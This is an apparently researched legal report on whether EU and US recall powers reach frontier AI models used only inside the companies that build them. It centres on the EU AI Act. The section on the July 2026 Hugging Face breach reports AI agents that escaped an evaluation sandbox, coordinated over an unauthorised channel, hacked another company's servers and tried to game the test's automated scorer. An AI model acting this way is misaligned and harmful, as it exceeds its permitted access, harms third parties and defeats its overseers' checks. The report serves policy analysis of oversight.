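# Legal powers over frontier AI models used only inside the companies that build them

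## What internal-only models are, and why recall powers look to the market

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States. Developers usually release them as chatbots, coding tools or paid services for other software firms. Before a model's release, its developer's staff have often used it for weeks or months, and some models are never released. Most of the legal powers that let authorities pull a dangerous product from use were written for goods that a maker supplies to somebody else, so it is unclear whether they cover a model that only its maker uses.

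### Models that stay inside the company

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the usual definition of internal deployment, which is making an AI system available for access or use only within the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adopts this definition and distinguishes internal deployment, when a system already does useful work, from development, when it is still being built. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) adds that internal deployment can be temporary or permanent. An internal-only model is a model in internal deployment that its developer has not released and may never release.

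A model is a set of numerical weights and the architecture that runs them. An AI system is the model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it act. Some laws cover systems and others cover models, so whether a rule applies can depend on this distinction.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, use a different definition. They count any model that does "privileged tasks" inside a lab, meaning tasks that shape the developer's research or infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. They do so because the usual definition leaves out models that do safety-critical work inside the company but are also on sale. That is a fair point about risk, but the narrower definition is more useful for legal triggers, because putting a model on sale already triggers most product rules.

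The best-known internal use is writing software. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI generated roughly 90% of the company's internal code. Charnock and colleagues list internal uses in AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models, safety research and maintaining the company's core infrastructure. They give the example of OpenAI's research team, which used the coding tool Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Pistillo also mentions work in legal and personnel departments.

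Researchers worry most about companies using internal models to build the next model. Amodei has said that Claude, Anthropic's model, plays a very active part in designing its successor, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Kwon and Casper conclude from this that internal deployment affects what is later released to the public. How a company uses its best model this year shapes which products exist next year, and nobody outside the company can inspect that choice.

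Internal versions also tend to have fewer restraints. A public chatbot has content filters, usage limits and training to refuse harmful requests. Kwon and Casper report that staff may work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may also read proprietary code, change experimental code or start training runs, which an outside customer could not let it do. Two systems built on the same model can therefore carry quite different risks, and the internal one may be riskier.

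### How far ahead internal models run

OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, cites OpenAI's own account of those months as a period of safety research, risk assessment and iteration. Pistillo finds signs of the same practice with later models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic gave staff several snapshots of Opus 4.6 while late-stage training continued.

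A lead in months runs from a model's first internal use to its release, so it can't be calculated for a model that is never released. Anthropic described such a model in August 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company's risk report covered an unreleased "Model 2" that appeared stronger than Mythos 5, then the top model in its range. Staff used both models heavily for coding, agentic work (tasks that a model carries out over many steps by itself) and data generation. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. Model 2's gain in performance was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. But Anthropic was less confident in its risk assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases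 in capability.

By late November the gap between internal and public models had apparently widened. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They told Mills that both companies held unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and keep them for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The sources are anonymous and did not quantify the gap, but there is some public evidence for it. A mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for over 150 years, while working with a research version of Claude that the company had not released.

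Stix and colleagues had anticipated this possibility in April 2025, when they wrote that the most capable systems might stay inside their companies for their entire service life. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views*, half expected AI labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public deployment. One of them suggested that a company could train a large model, keep it internal, and sell cheaper models trained on its output, partly because releasing the large model would let rivals copy it in the same way. Others in the study gave reasons why companies might release such models, including the need to earn money from expensive models and the industry's habit of boasting. The sample is small and these were forecasts, but Model 2 fits the pattern that half of the 20 expected.

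### What an authority does with a dangerous product

Product-safety law assumes that products pass from a maker through sellers to users. Suppose that a company sells an electric heater and some of the heaters catch fire. Buyers complain, fire services file reports, and an inspector can buy one from a shop to test. The safety authority can then stop the sale of heaters still in warehouses and shops, and have those already in people's homes returned or made harmless.

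In EU product law, *withdrawal* is any measure that keeps a product in the supply chain from becoming available on the market, and *recall* is any measure to get back a product that end users already have. The EU AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets common rules for AI across the Union, uses both terms for AI systems and adapts recall to software. Under the Act, recall means getting a system returned to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use, and it applies to systems the provider has made available to deployers. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority.

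Two further terms describe how a product comes under the rules. *Placing on the market* happens when a company, as part of a commercial activity, first supplies an AI system or a general-purpose AI model to be distributed or used on the EU market, whether paid or free. The Act uses "general-purpose AI model" to mean a model that can do a wide range of tasks and that others can build into many systems. *Putting into service* is the supply of an AI system for first use in the Union for its intended purpose, either directly to a deployer or for the provider's own use.

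The United States has no general equivalent for AI, but its law on consumer products follows similar logic. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can, after a hearing, order a manufacturer, distributor or retailer to stop distributing a product that presents a substantial hazard. It can also order the company to warn the public and to repair the product, replace it or refund the price. Most companies agree to a recall before the Commission orders one. The Act covers articles made or distributed for consumers to buy or use at home, at school, in recreation and the like.

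Kwon and Casper argue that the gaps in frontier AI rules were carried over from this kind of regulation. Lawmakers assumed that development ends before deployment begins, that the risk comes from use by outsiders, and that duties should start when a product enters the market. These assumptions are reasonable for heaters. A heater that never leaves the factory can start a fire there, which workplace and fire-safety rules cover, but it cannot start one in a house in another city.

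### Why the words fit badly when maker and user are the same

*Placing on the market* requires supplying something to somebody. A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers and lets only its own staff use the model has not supplied it to anybody, at least in the ordinary sense of the word. The model's output may well reach the market, as code in a product or as training data for a model the company sells. It is disputed whether that is enough to bring the internal model itself under the AI Act.

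*Putting into service* comes closer, because it expressly includes own use. But the definition refers to AI systems, not models, and to an intended purpose, and it requires use in the Union. A research prototype may run on US servers and have no purpose beyond finding out what it can do. Pistillo treats the coverage of internal deployment as an open question, with serious arguments on each side.

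*Withdrawal* fits worst of all. It keeps a product from reaching the market, and an internal-only model is not on its way there. A company ordered to withdraw such a model would already be in compliance and could keep using it as before.

The AI Act's definition of *recall* covers both returning a system to its provider and disabling its use. An internal model cannot be returned, because the provider has had it all along. An authority would want a developer to disable the use of a dangerous internal model, but the definition applies to systems that the provider has made available to deployers. A developer that uses its own system may count as a deployer, but it takes some legal argument to show that a company has made a system available to itself.

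The American remedies run into a similar problem sooner, because the Consumer Product Safety Act does not cover an internal research model, which is not an article that consumers buy or use. If the Act did cover it, the Commission could order the company to stop distribution and refund purchasers, but these orders would have no effect because the company has neither distributed nor sold the model.

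The difficulty is practical as well as verbal. Authorities usually find out about dangerous products because the products are in public use. For public AI systems, Kwon and Casper list user reports, outside research, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors as sources of information. An internal system ordinarily produces none of these, so a regulator learns what the company chooses to tell it. An internal model is also harder to identify than a batch of heaters with serial numbers, because staff can retrain it continuously, connect it to other systems and make variants of it, without keeping the fixed versions that customers demand.

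In other fields, lawmakers have sometimes acted before a product reaches the market. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear plants have federal inspectors on site, and that drug companies must give the Food and Drug Administration trial protocols before and during testing. Stix and colleagues found rules that apply at the research stage to dangerous pathogens, new chemicals, pesticides and experimental aircraft. All of these can do harm outside the building while people are still working on them. In the summer of 2026 it became clear that AI models can too.

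### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into parts of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for many developers. Agents are AI models with software tools that let them act over many steps without a person directing each one. These agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The test was supposed to take place in an isolated environment, but the agents got out, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face without being told to.

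OpenAI stated in its 26 August technical report that agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts belonging to customers of other services. In separate activity, agents reached OpenAI's own research infrastructure, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

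No person told the agents to do any of this. They had been assigned very hard, in some cases perhaps impossible, cybersecurity problems. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises a parallel investigation by two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research. They identified about 1,200 agents that had communicated over a channel OpenAI had not authorised, about 700 of which went on to take part in the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept answers they had not properly earned. OpenAI had asked the firms to look only at 7 to 13 July, so the public depends on OpenAI's own account of the weeks before and after.

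Two models were involved. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers. The other did most of the work. OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls it Internal Model 1, or IM1. It was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other things. Only a few staff used it, for internal research, and OpenAI had never meant to release it.

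The incident supports what Kwon and Casper wrote about weaker restraints inside the company. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and the tests lacked the monitoring that covered most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI later tested how readily a model would attack infrastructure during the same evaluation, and found that the standard instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. This is the developer's own measurement on one evaluation, but the size of the difference suggests that a safety check on the public version would have revealed little about the internal one.

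Outsiders learned of these events in pieces. The dates below come from the accounts of OpenAI, Axios and Forlini.

| Date in 2026 | Event | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents going online against the rules | 26 August |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop | 26 August |
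| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the breach to its own models and informs Hugging Face | 21 July, from OpenAI |
| By 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down work with IM1's model family and locked the weights | 28 July in outline, 26 August in detail |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and running of IM1 and of models derived from it | 26 August |
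| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more saved version from the same family | 26 August |

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI agent system was responsible but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. After an internal alert on 19 July, its investigators traced the breach to one of its models the next day. So for about a week after the break-in ended, no authority could have ordered anyone to stop the model responsible, because nobody had identified it.

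The description of the model changed as well. In its disclosure of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". In an update on 28 July, it said that the second model was an internal-only research prototype and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. There is no reason to think the first wording was meant to mislead, but the difference matters under a law that applies only from release. Such a law will eventually cover a pre-release model but may never cover a prototype that stays inside the company. The developer decides which kind a model is and can later change that decision.

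It is also debatable whether IM1 was in internal deployment when it attacked. Staff used it for research, which suggests deployment, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were undergoing an evaluation, which looks more like development. A law that applies to the "internal use" of a model would have to settle whether an evaluation counts as use, even though the harm to Hugging Face was the same either way.

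What OpenAI did with the model itself matters most for legal powers. In its update of 28 July, OpenAI announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model from research access. According to the August report, OpenAI moved the saved versions of the model family into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. One more active version was discovered on 29 July, a day after the announcement, which shows how hard it can be even for the developer to account for every copy. An outside authority giving the same order would have had to define the model, its saved versions and its derivatives, and then find some way to check that OpenAI had complied.

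OpenAI called the measure a quarantine, which can be lifted, and did not report deleting the model. The closest term in the AI Act is disabling a system's use, which the Act treats as a form of recall, although OpenAI had not released the model and there was no product to return.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in the weeks that followed, OpenAI also chose to pause reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models meant for deployment, and that its largest planned training run of this kind remained on hold. Anthropic and Meta both disclosed after the incident that their models had also hacked real-world systems during testing.

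In the week of 24 August, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the incident, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents, according to Axios. By then OpenAI had kept IM1 out of use for a month. Subpoenas and preservation requests can establish what happened and may lead to a case, perhaps under computer-crime law, but they do not switch a model off.

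OpenAI had strong reasons to deactivate, encrypt and restrict IM1. The victim was a well-known company, the breach was public, and IM1 earned no money from customers. A developer whose best internal model was writing most of its code, or training its successor, would have more to lose by shutting it down and might prefer to patch the test environment and keep using the model. If OpenAI had made that choice in July 2026, could anyone have ordered it to take the steps it took?

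## Whether the EU AI Act covers a model that is never released

The EU's AI Office can use its powers under Article 93 to have an unreleased general-purpose AI model restricted, withdrawn or recalled only if the AI Act applies to that model. No article of the Act mentions internal deployment by name, so lawyers must rely on definitions written with products in mind and on the recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose.

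The first major amendment to the Act came into force in July 2026, according to a law firm's newsletter, Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing Frontier AI Models Gone Rogue* (2026). In its summary of the proposal, the European Commission listed a later timetable for high-risk systems, lighter paperwork for mid-sized companies and more central oversight by the AI Office, but no change to the rules on internal use. The amendment does not seem to have settled whether the Act covers unreleased models. In September, Andrš (2026) wrote in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that they "may still fall" under the Act and that companies cannot assume otherwise.

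### Systems and models have different triggers

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers, wherever they are established, that place AI systems or general-purpose AI models on the EU market or put AI systems into service in the EU. The provision does not mention putting general-purpose models into service. Because Article 3(11) defines putting into service to include the provider's own use, a developer that uses its own system in the EU comes under the Act more easily than one that uses its own model.

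The duties for AI systems and AI models also differ, and here the model rules matter more. For systems, the Act bans certain practices, regulates high-risk uses in listed fields such as employment and law enforcement, and requires some transparency. The European Commission confirms that the Act sets no obligations for other systems. A tool that writes software or plans experiments normally falls outside the listed fields, so the Act could cover an internal research assistant as a system and still impose almost no duties on its developer.

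The Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), which a frontier model will normally exceed. Whether these duties apply to a developer that only uses such a model internally therefore depends mainly on whether it has placed the model on the market.

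### Three ways to reach an internal system

Pistillo has published the most detailed analysis, first in a memorandum summarised in Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) and then in a legal commentary of May 2026. He finds three ways to bring an internal system under the Act, in addition to a broad reading of "placing on the market" that would cover both systems and models.

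The Act could most directly cover an unreleased model through its definition of putting into service, which includes supplying a system for the provider's own use. The Act does not define supply, but Pistillo takes it to mean making the system available. The definition of an AI system does not distinguish between users inside and outside the company. The system must also have an intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material or technical documentation. A developer that gives its engineers an unreleased coding assistant with a page of instructions has probably met that condition, but a research prototype with no set use may not meet it.

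Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers established or located in the Union. Pistillo sees nothing in the definition of a deployer that excludes a provider's own staff. Engineers in a Paris office who use an agent built in California could therefore bring their employer under the Act as a deployer. This route depends on much the same facts as the own-use route, so it adds little unless a court reads "putting into service" narrowly.

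Article 2(1)(c) also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the output of their AI system is used in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign developer that runs an AI research system abroad and shares its results with staff in the EU, who then use them. Output includes predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, and internal systems produce all of these.

The reach of this provision is one of the least certain points in the Act. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, traces the provision partly to a fear that companies would avoid the rules by sending data abroad for processing and bringing only the result back. Read literally, it covers much more than that, and one AI-generated post made in the United States and shared in Europe could bring the AI system's provider into scope. The Commission's guidelines on transparency now advise that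 "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" should not trigger the obligations by itself. If a developer deliberately sends research results to its own European office, their use there would be hard to describe as incidental.

However, Article 2(1)(c) applies only to AI systems. It does not mean that the developer has placed the underlying model on the market, so on a literal reading it does not trigger the duties for models with systemic risk.

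### How internal use could place a model on the market

Placing a model on the market requires supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", and Pistillo considers a broad reading of this phrase. The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. The EU's deforestation regulation also includes use in the trader's own business. If that broader meaning applied to AI, a developer that made a model available to its European staff for their work would have placed it on the market.

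Pistillo himself doubts this reading, and the doubts seem justified. The reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the phrase and removes most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. The wording also differs, with Article 3(11) referring to use "in the Union" and Article 3(10) to use "on the Union market". If a company's own business use counted as placing on the market, lawmakers would have had little reason to mention own use separately.

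Pistillo finds an argument from Recital 97 more persuasive. Under this recital, when a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and then makes the system available on the market or puts it into service, the model should count as placed on the market. The argument has three steps:

1. A developer that wants useful work from an internal model combines it with tools, an interface and permissions, which makes it part of an AI system.
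2. When staff in the EU start to use the system, the developer has put it into service there.
3. Recital 97 then treats the model as placed on the market, and the duties for general-purpose models apply.

On this argument, the Act would exclude only bare models, such as a set of weights that researchers have not connected to anything. Few models would qualify, because companies nearly always have to integrate a model to use it internally, and they usually do so before release.

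The weak point in relying on Recital 97 is that a recital is not an operative rule. The EU's Court of Justice accepted in 1989 that a recital can help interpret a rule, but under its case law a recital cannot depart from the articles. Article 2(1)(a) mentions putting into service for systems but not for models, so a developer could object to using Recital 97 to restore what the article omits. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a professional association for privacy specialists, takes the narrower position that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market.

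Pistillo replies that, under the narrow reading, the Act would oddly cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the strongest general-purpose ones. Recital 97 offers better evidence against this reading. It exempts certain "purely internal processes", which would be pointless if internal use could never bring a model under the Act.

### The exemption for purely internal processes

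Under that sentence, the duties for models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons. A developer loses the exemption if its internal use fails either condition.

Pistillo quotes this sentence in a footnote but leaves it out of his main argument, though it is a developer's most natural defence. He also cites the Commission's July 2025 guidelines to support the broad reading of "placing on the market", because their examples include a model used for internal processes. The full example is narrower than his quotation suggests. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a law firm's summary, the guidelines list internal processes only if they are essential for providing a product or service to third parties or affect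 the rights of natural persons in the Union.

The Commission has since loosened the wording slightly. In a Q&A on general-purpose models, which the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026) reported as new in mid-2026, it states that internal use constitutes placing a model on the market "at least if" the use is essential for a product or service on the Union market or affects the rights of people in the Union. "At least" leaves room for other internal uses to count, but the Commission has not named any.

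An older statement may matter more for frontier models. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of answers from December 2024, the European Commission read the exemption as not covering models with systemic risk. The recital supports this reading, since under it such models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. If the reading is right, a developer cannot avoid these obligations by showing that its most powerful internal model is not essential to any product.

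Even without the exemption, a developer is covered only if it has placed the model on the market, at least through its own system in the EU. The mid-2026 answer on internal use applies the "essential" test to all general-purpose models, with no separate rule for those with systemic risk. A developer could cite that answer in its defence, and the Commission could reply that "at least if" was never meant to introduce a complete list.

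The condition about people's rights receives less attention, but it could decide some cases. A model that helps a personnel department choose which European employees to promote affects their rights even if no customer depends on it. An internal agent that broke into another company's systems and read Europeans' personal data might also affect rights. In that case, however, the duties meant to prevent such harm would apply only after it had happened.

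### Is research on the next model essential to a product?

Some internal uses are closely tied to a product. If an unreleased model screens every request to a public chatbot, the company could not provide the chatbot in its present form without that model. Other uses are merely profitable. One is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent built on Gemini models, which Pistillo uses as an illustration. It improved the efficiency of Google's data centres, its chip design and the training of the models AlphaEvolve is built on. Without these gains, Google could have kept providing its services at higher cost.

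Using a model internally for research on its successor is harder to classify, and the Commission's answer on internal use gives no example of it. A developer's best argument is that this research is not part of "providing" a product. Customers use the model on sale today and would not notice if the research model disappeared, and the successor has no customers yet. The developer could also argue that the research model is useful but not "essential", because human researchers could do the same work more slowly.

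The argument for coverage is that these companies sell access to models that rivals overtake within months, so they need to keep developing new ones to stay in business. If an internal model writes the code that trains its successor, or produces the data the successor learns from, its work becomes part of a product the company sells. A company that could not build its products without the internal model would find it hard to argue that the model is inessential.

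The argument for coverage is strongest when the internal model's output goes into a product, and weakest when researchers use the model to explore ideas that may never lead to one. For example, a developer might keep a large model internal and sell a smaller one trained on its output. The smaller model would not exist in that form without the larger one. However, the European Commission counts only the computation spent on generating private training data towards the smaller model's total, not the computation spent on training the larger model. It treats the two models as separate in this respect, so selling the smaller one does not automatically bring the larger one under the Act. An authority would have to show that the larger model's own internal use was essential.

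Timing makes the test awkward to apply. Most research directions fail, and nobody may know during the work whether it will shape a product. To act early, an authority would have to prove that a future product depends on present research, using facts that only the developer has. The connection would be easier to prove once the successor was on sale, but by then the developer would already have used the internal model for that research.

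### The research exclusions

Developers can also argue that an internal model falls under one of three overlapping exclusions for research. Some of these concern work done *on* a model and others work done *with* it, a difference that matters for automated research.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on AI systems or models before anyone places them on the market or puts them into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Pistillo reads the article as the counterpart of the triggers, because it describes the time before they apply. It could cover planning, pre-training (the long first stage, when a model learns from vast amounts of data) and later fine-tuning, although he finds it unclear whether it covers all of these stages. On his reading, putting a system into service for internal use ends the exclusion, just as a public launch does.

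The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, written for general readers, gives less support to the view that the Act covers models used only internally. It describes the exempt activities as those that take place before release on the market. If only release ended the exemption, a developer could rely on it for as long as it kept a model internal. But Article 2(8) also mentions putting a model into service, and the article takes precedence over a summary.

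Article 3(63) has a similar exclusion in its definition of a general-purpose model, which leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". This is probably the strongest text for the developer, because an automated researcher is literally a model used for research. Recital 97 limits the exclusion to models used for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping, but the article does not include that limit.

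The exclusion could also refer only to models that are themselves under study, such as prototypes. Recital 25 supports this reading for AI systems, because it keeps under the Act any system that may be used to conduct research and development, unless the system falls under the special exclusion for science. It would be odd if the Act covered a research tool as a system but excluded the model inside it because the tool was doing research. The word "before" is also ambiguous. It may imply that a release will follow, or it may include models that are never released.

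Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models from the Act, along with what they produce, if scientific research and development is the only purpose for which a company built them and put them into service. Both development and use must serve only that purpose, so a general-purpose model that is also used to answer emails and write product code does not qualify. Pistillo leaves open the possibility that a system built only for science could qualify even if it contains a general-purpose model that does not, because the article covers systems "or" models.

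### What chemicals law suggests about "scientific" research

The AI Act does not define scientific research. Recital 25 contrasts it with product-oriented research, which loses its exemption once the system is in service. Pistillo looks for a boundary between the two in REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, which also treats them differently.

REACH defines scientific research and development as experiments, analysis or chemical research done under controlled conditions, using less than one tonne of a substance a year. Conditions are controlled when the researchers take measures to limit people's and the environment's exposure to the substance. REACH defines product- and process-oriented research as scientific development related to developing a product or further developing a substance. The European Chemicals Agency gives the example of improving a production process in a pilot plant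 or in full-scale production.

Pistillo takes two tests from this, one of scale (whether the work happens in the equivalent of a laboratory) and one of purpose (whether it aims at better products or at knowledge). Research into using graphics chips more efficiently, or into patching weaknesses in existing AI systems, would be product-oriented. Scientific research would include work on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault, such as a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, so that they can study it. Pistillo also counts interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model computes its answers, and an AI model of how a fruit fly walks and flies.

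The comparison with chemicals law is useful mainly because it draws attention to containment. That law can be lenient with laboratories because little of the substance gets out. After the escape from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026, a developer cannot show that conditions are controlled merely by calling something an experiment.

But both tests are hard to apply in borderline cases. No AI threshold corresponds to REACH's one tonne a year, and some projects that are clearly scientific are enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider. EU data protection law interprets scientific research more broadly than REACH does. Its recitals include technological development, applied research and privately funded research. If a court borrowed that interpretation, much of an AI company's research could count as scientific. Purpose is also hard to establish, because a discovery about how models learn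 may begin as basic science and later become the design of a product. Pistillo accepts that the boundary is unclear and offers REACH only as a starting point.

Article 2(6) exempts a model only if scientific research and development is its "sole purpose", however generously research is defined. A company that trains a model to automate its research and expects to sell the results also has a commercial purpose. This is a good reason to think the exemption will rarely cover a frontier developer's automated researcher.

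### Models on their way to release

The Act may already apply to a model that its developer plans to sell in the EU, even while only staff can use it. The duties for models with systemic risk apply throughout a model's lifecycle, which the Commission considers to begin with the large pre-training run, according to Freshfields. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold of 10^25 operations, which they can often know before training ends. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reported an argument from commentators that the AI Office had a legal basis to seek some oversight of Anthropic's Mythos model "if it is planned for deployment in the EU market".

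That condition makes the developer's intention important, but the European Commission's statements are not fully consistent on this. Its *General FAQ* applies the duty to notify to models "to be placed on the EU market". Its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says developers must notify when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and does not mention a planned release. The formal definition of a provider of a general-purpose model requires placing it on the market, which favours the FAQ's version. If that version is correct, a developer that has not decided whether to release a model can argue that it has no duty yet.

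The European Commission partly closes this gap by treating every version that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, whatever the versions are called. If one version is on sale in the EU, the Commission would consider a more capable internal version from the same run, or one without safety training, to be part of a model already on the market. The developer's duties would then cover that internal version without any need to argue about own use or essential processes.

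For a developer that follows this interpretation, the Act's coverage is uncertain for models from a pre-training run that has led to no EU product. The July incident did not clearly test such a case, because one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the July incident.

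### Which readings are settled

The European Commission will base its enforcement of the Act on its guidelines, but they do not bind anyone else, and the Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A developer that ignores the guidelines therefore risks a dispute it might win only years later. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, and no court has yet ruled on internal use.

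| Reading | Basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The Act can apply to developers outside the EU | Article 2(1)(a) | Settled by the text |
| Own use of an AI system in the EU can put it into service | Article 3(11) | Clear in principle; no court has applied it to an internal prototype |
| The Act does not cover models built and used only for science | Article 2(6) | Settled in principle; the boundary with product research is untested |
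| A model inside the provider's own system counts as placed on the market once the system is in service | Recital 97 | The Commission agrees; untested in court |
| Internal use that is essential to an EU product places the model on the market | Recital 97 and the 2025 guidelines | The Commission's view; untested in court |
| Models with systemic risk cannot use the exemption for internal processes | Recital 97 and the 2024 answers | The Commission's view in 2024; untested in court |
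| Research on a future model is essential to a product | No direct authority | Open |
| Any business use by the provider's own staff in the EU places the model on the market | Broad reading of Articles 3(9) and 3(10) | Pistillo doubts it; untested in court |

### Three examples

*A coding agent used by staff in the EU.* A developer in California builds an agent on an unreleased frontier model and gives it to its engineers in Dublin, who use it to maintain the company's public chatbot. The agent is an AI system with a stated purpose, and its own provider is using it in the Union, so the developer has very probably put it into service. Under Recital 97, the model then counts as placed on the market. The exemption for internal processes is hard to claim because the agent's work goes into a service that Europeans use, and the model's systemic risk may rule it out anyway. The scientific research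 exemption in Article 2(6) does not cover maintaining a chatbot. The developer could still argue that a recital cannot extend the Act to a case that Article 2(1)(a) leaves out, but the Act is more likely to apply here than in the other two examples.

The same developer now uses the model as an automated researcher to design and train its successor. The model runs on American servers, and no employee in Europe has access. The developer has not put a system containing the model into service in the Union, so Recital 97 gives no basis for treating the model as placed on the market there. If the developer sends results to a European team, Article 2(1)(c) may cover the system, but that adds few duties.

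The remaining argument for coverage is the Commission's view that using a model internally counts as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product on the Union market. That view does not clearly depend on where the servers or the staff are. If the developer sells in Europe and cannot build its products without the automated researcher, the Commission could claim that the model is covered. The developer would answer that nobody has supplied the model for use on the Union market, that its use is research under Article 3(63), and that a successor still in training is not a product. The developer has the better case on the wording of the articles, and could strengthen it by keeping European staff away from the model.

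The Act very probably does not apply to a small language model that a team trains from scratch with a hidden fault and uses only to test whether later safety training removes the fault. The research exemption in Article 2(6) fits this example almost exactly, and the computation stays below 10^23 operations, the Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model.

The answer could be different if the team had planted the fault in a copy of the company's flagship model instead. The Commission's rule on pre-training runs treats the copy as a version of a model already on the market, but Article 2(6) excludes models developed and used only for science from the Act. The Commission has not explained which rule prevails, even though safety researchers have good reason to experiment on copies of the flagship if they want realistic results.

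## What the EU AI Office could order

If the AI Act covers an internal model under any of the disputed readings, the AI Office has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand information about the model, test it, request measures and fine its provider. Some articles give these powers to the AI Office and others to the European Commission, but the Act treats the two as one authority. The Commission prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough.

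### Information and access

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents that providers must keep under the Act, and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool. The tool probably matters more for internal models than for public ones, because a developer's staff may be the only source of information about an internal model besides the developer's own answers.

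If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting the board of member-state representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at Union level, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation and may request access to the model, including its source code.

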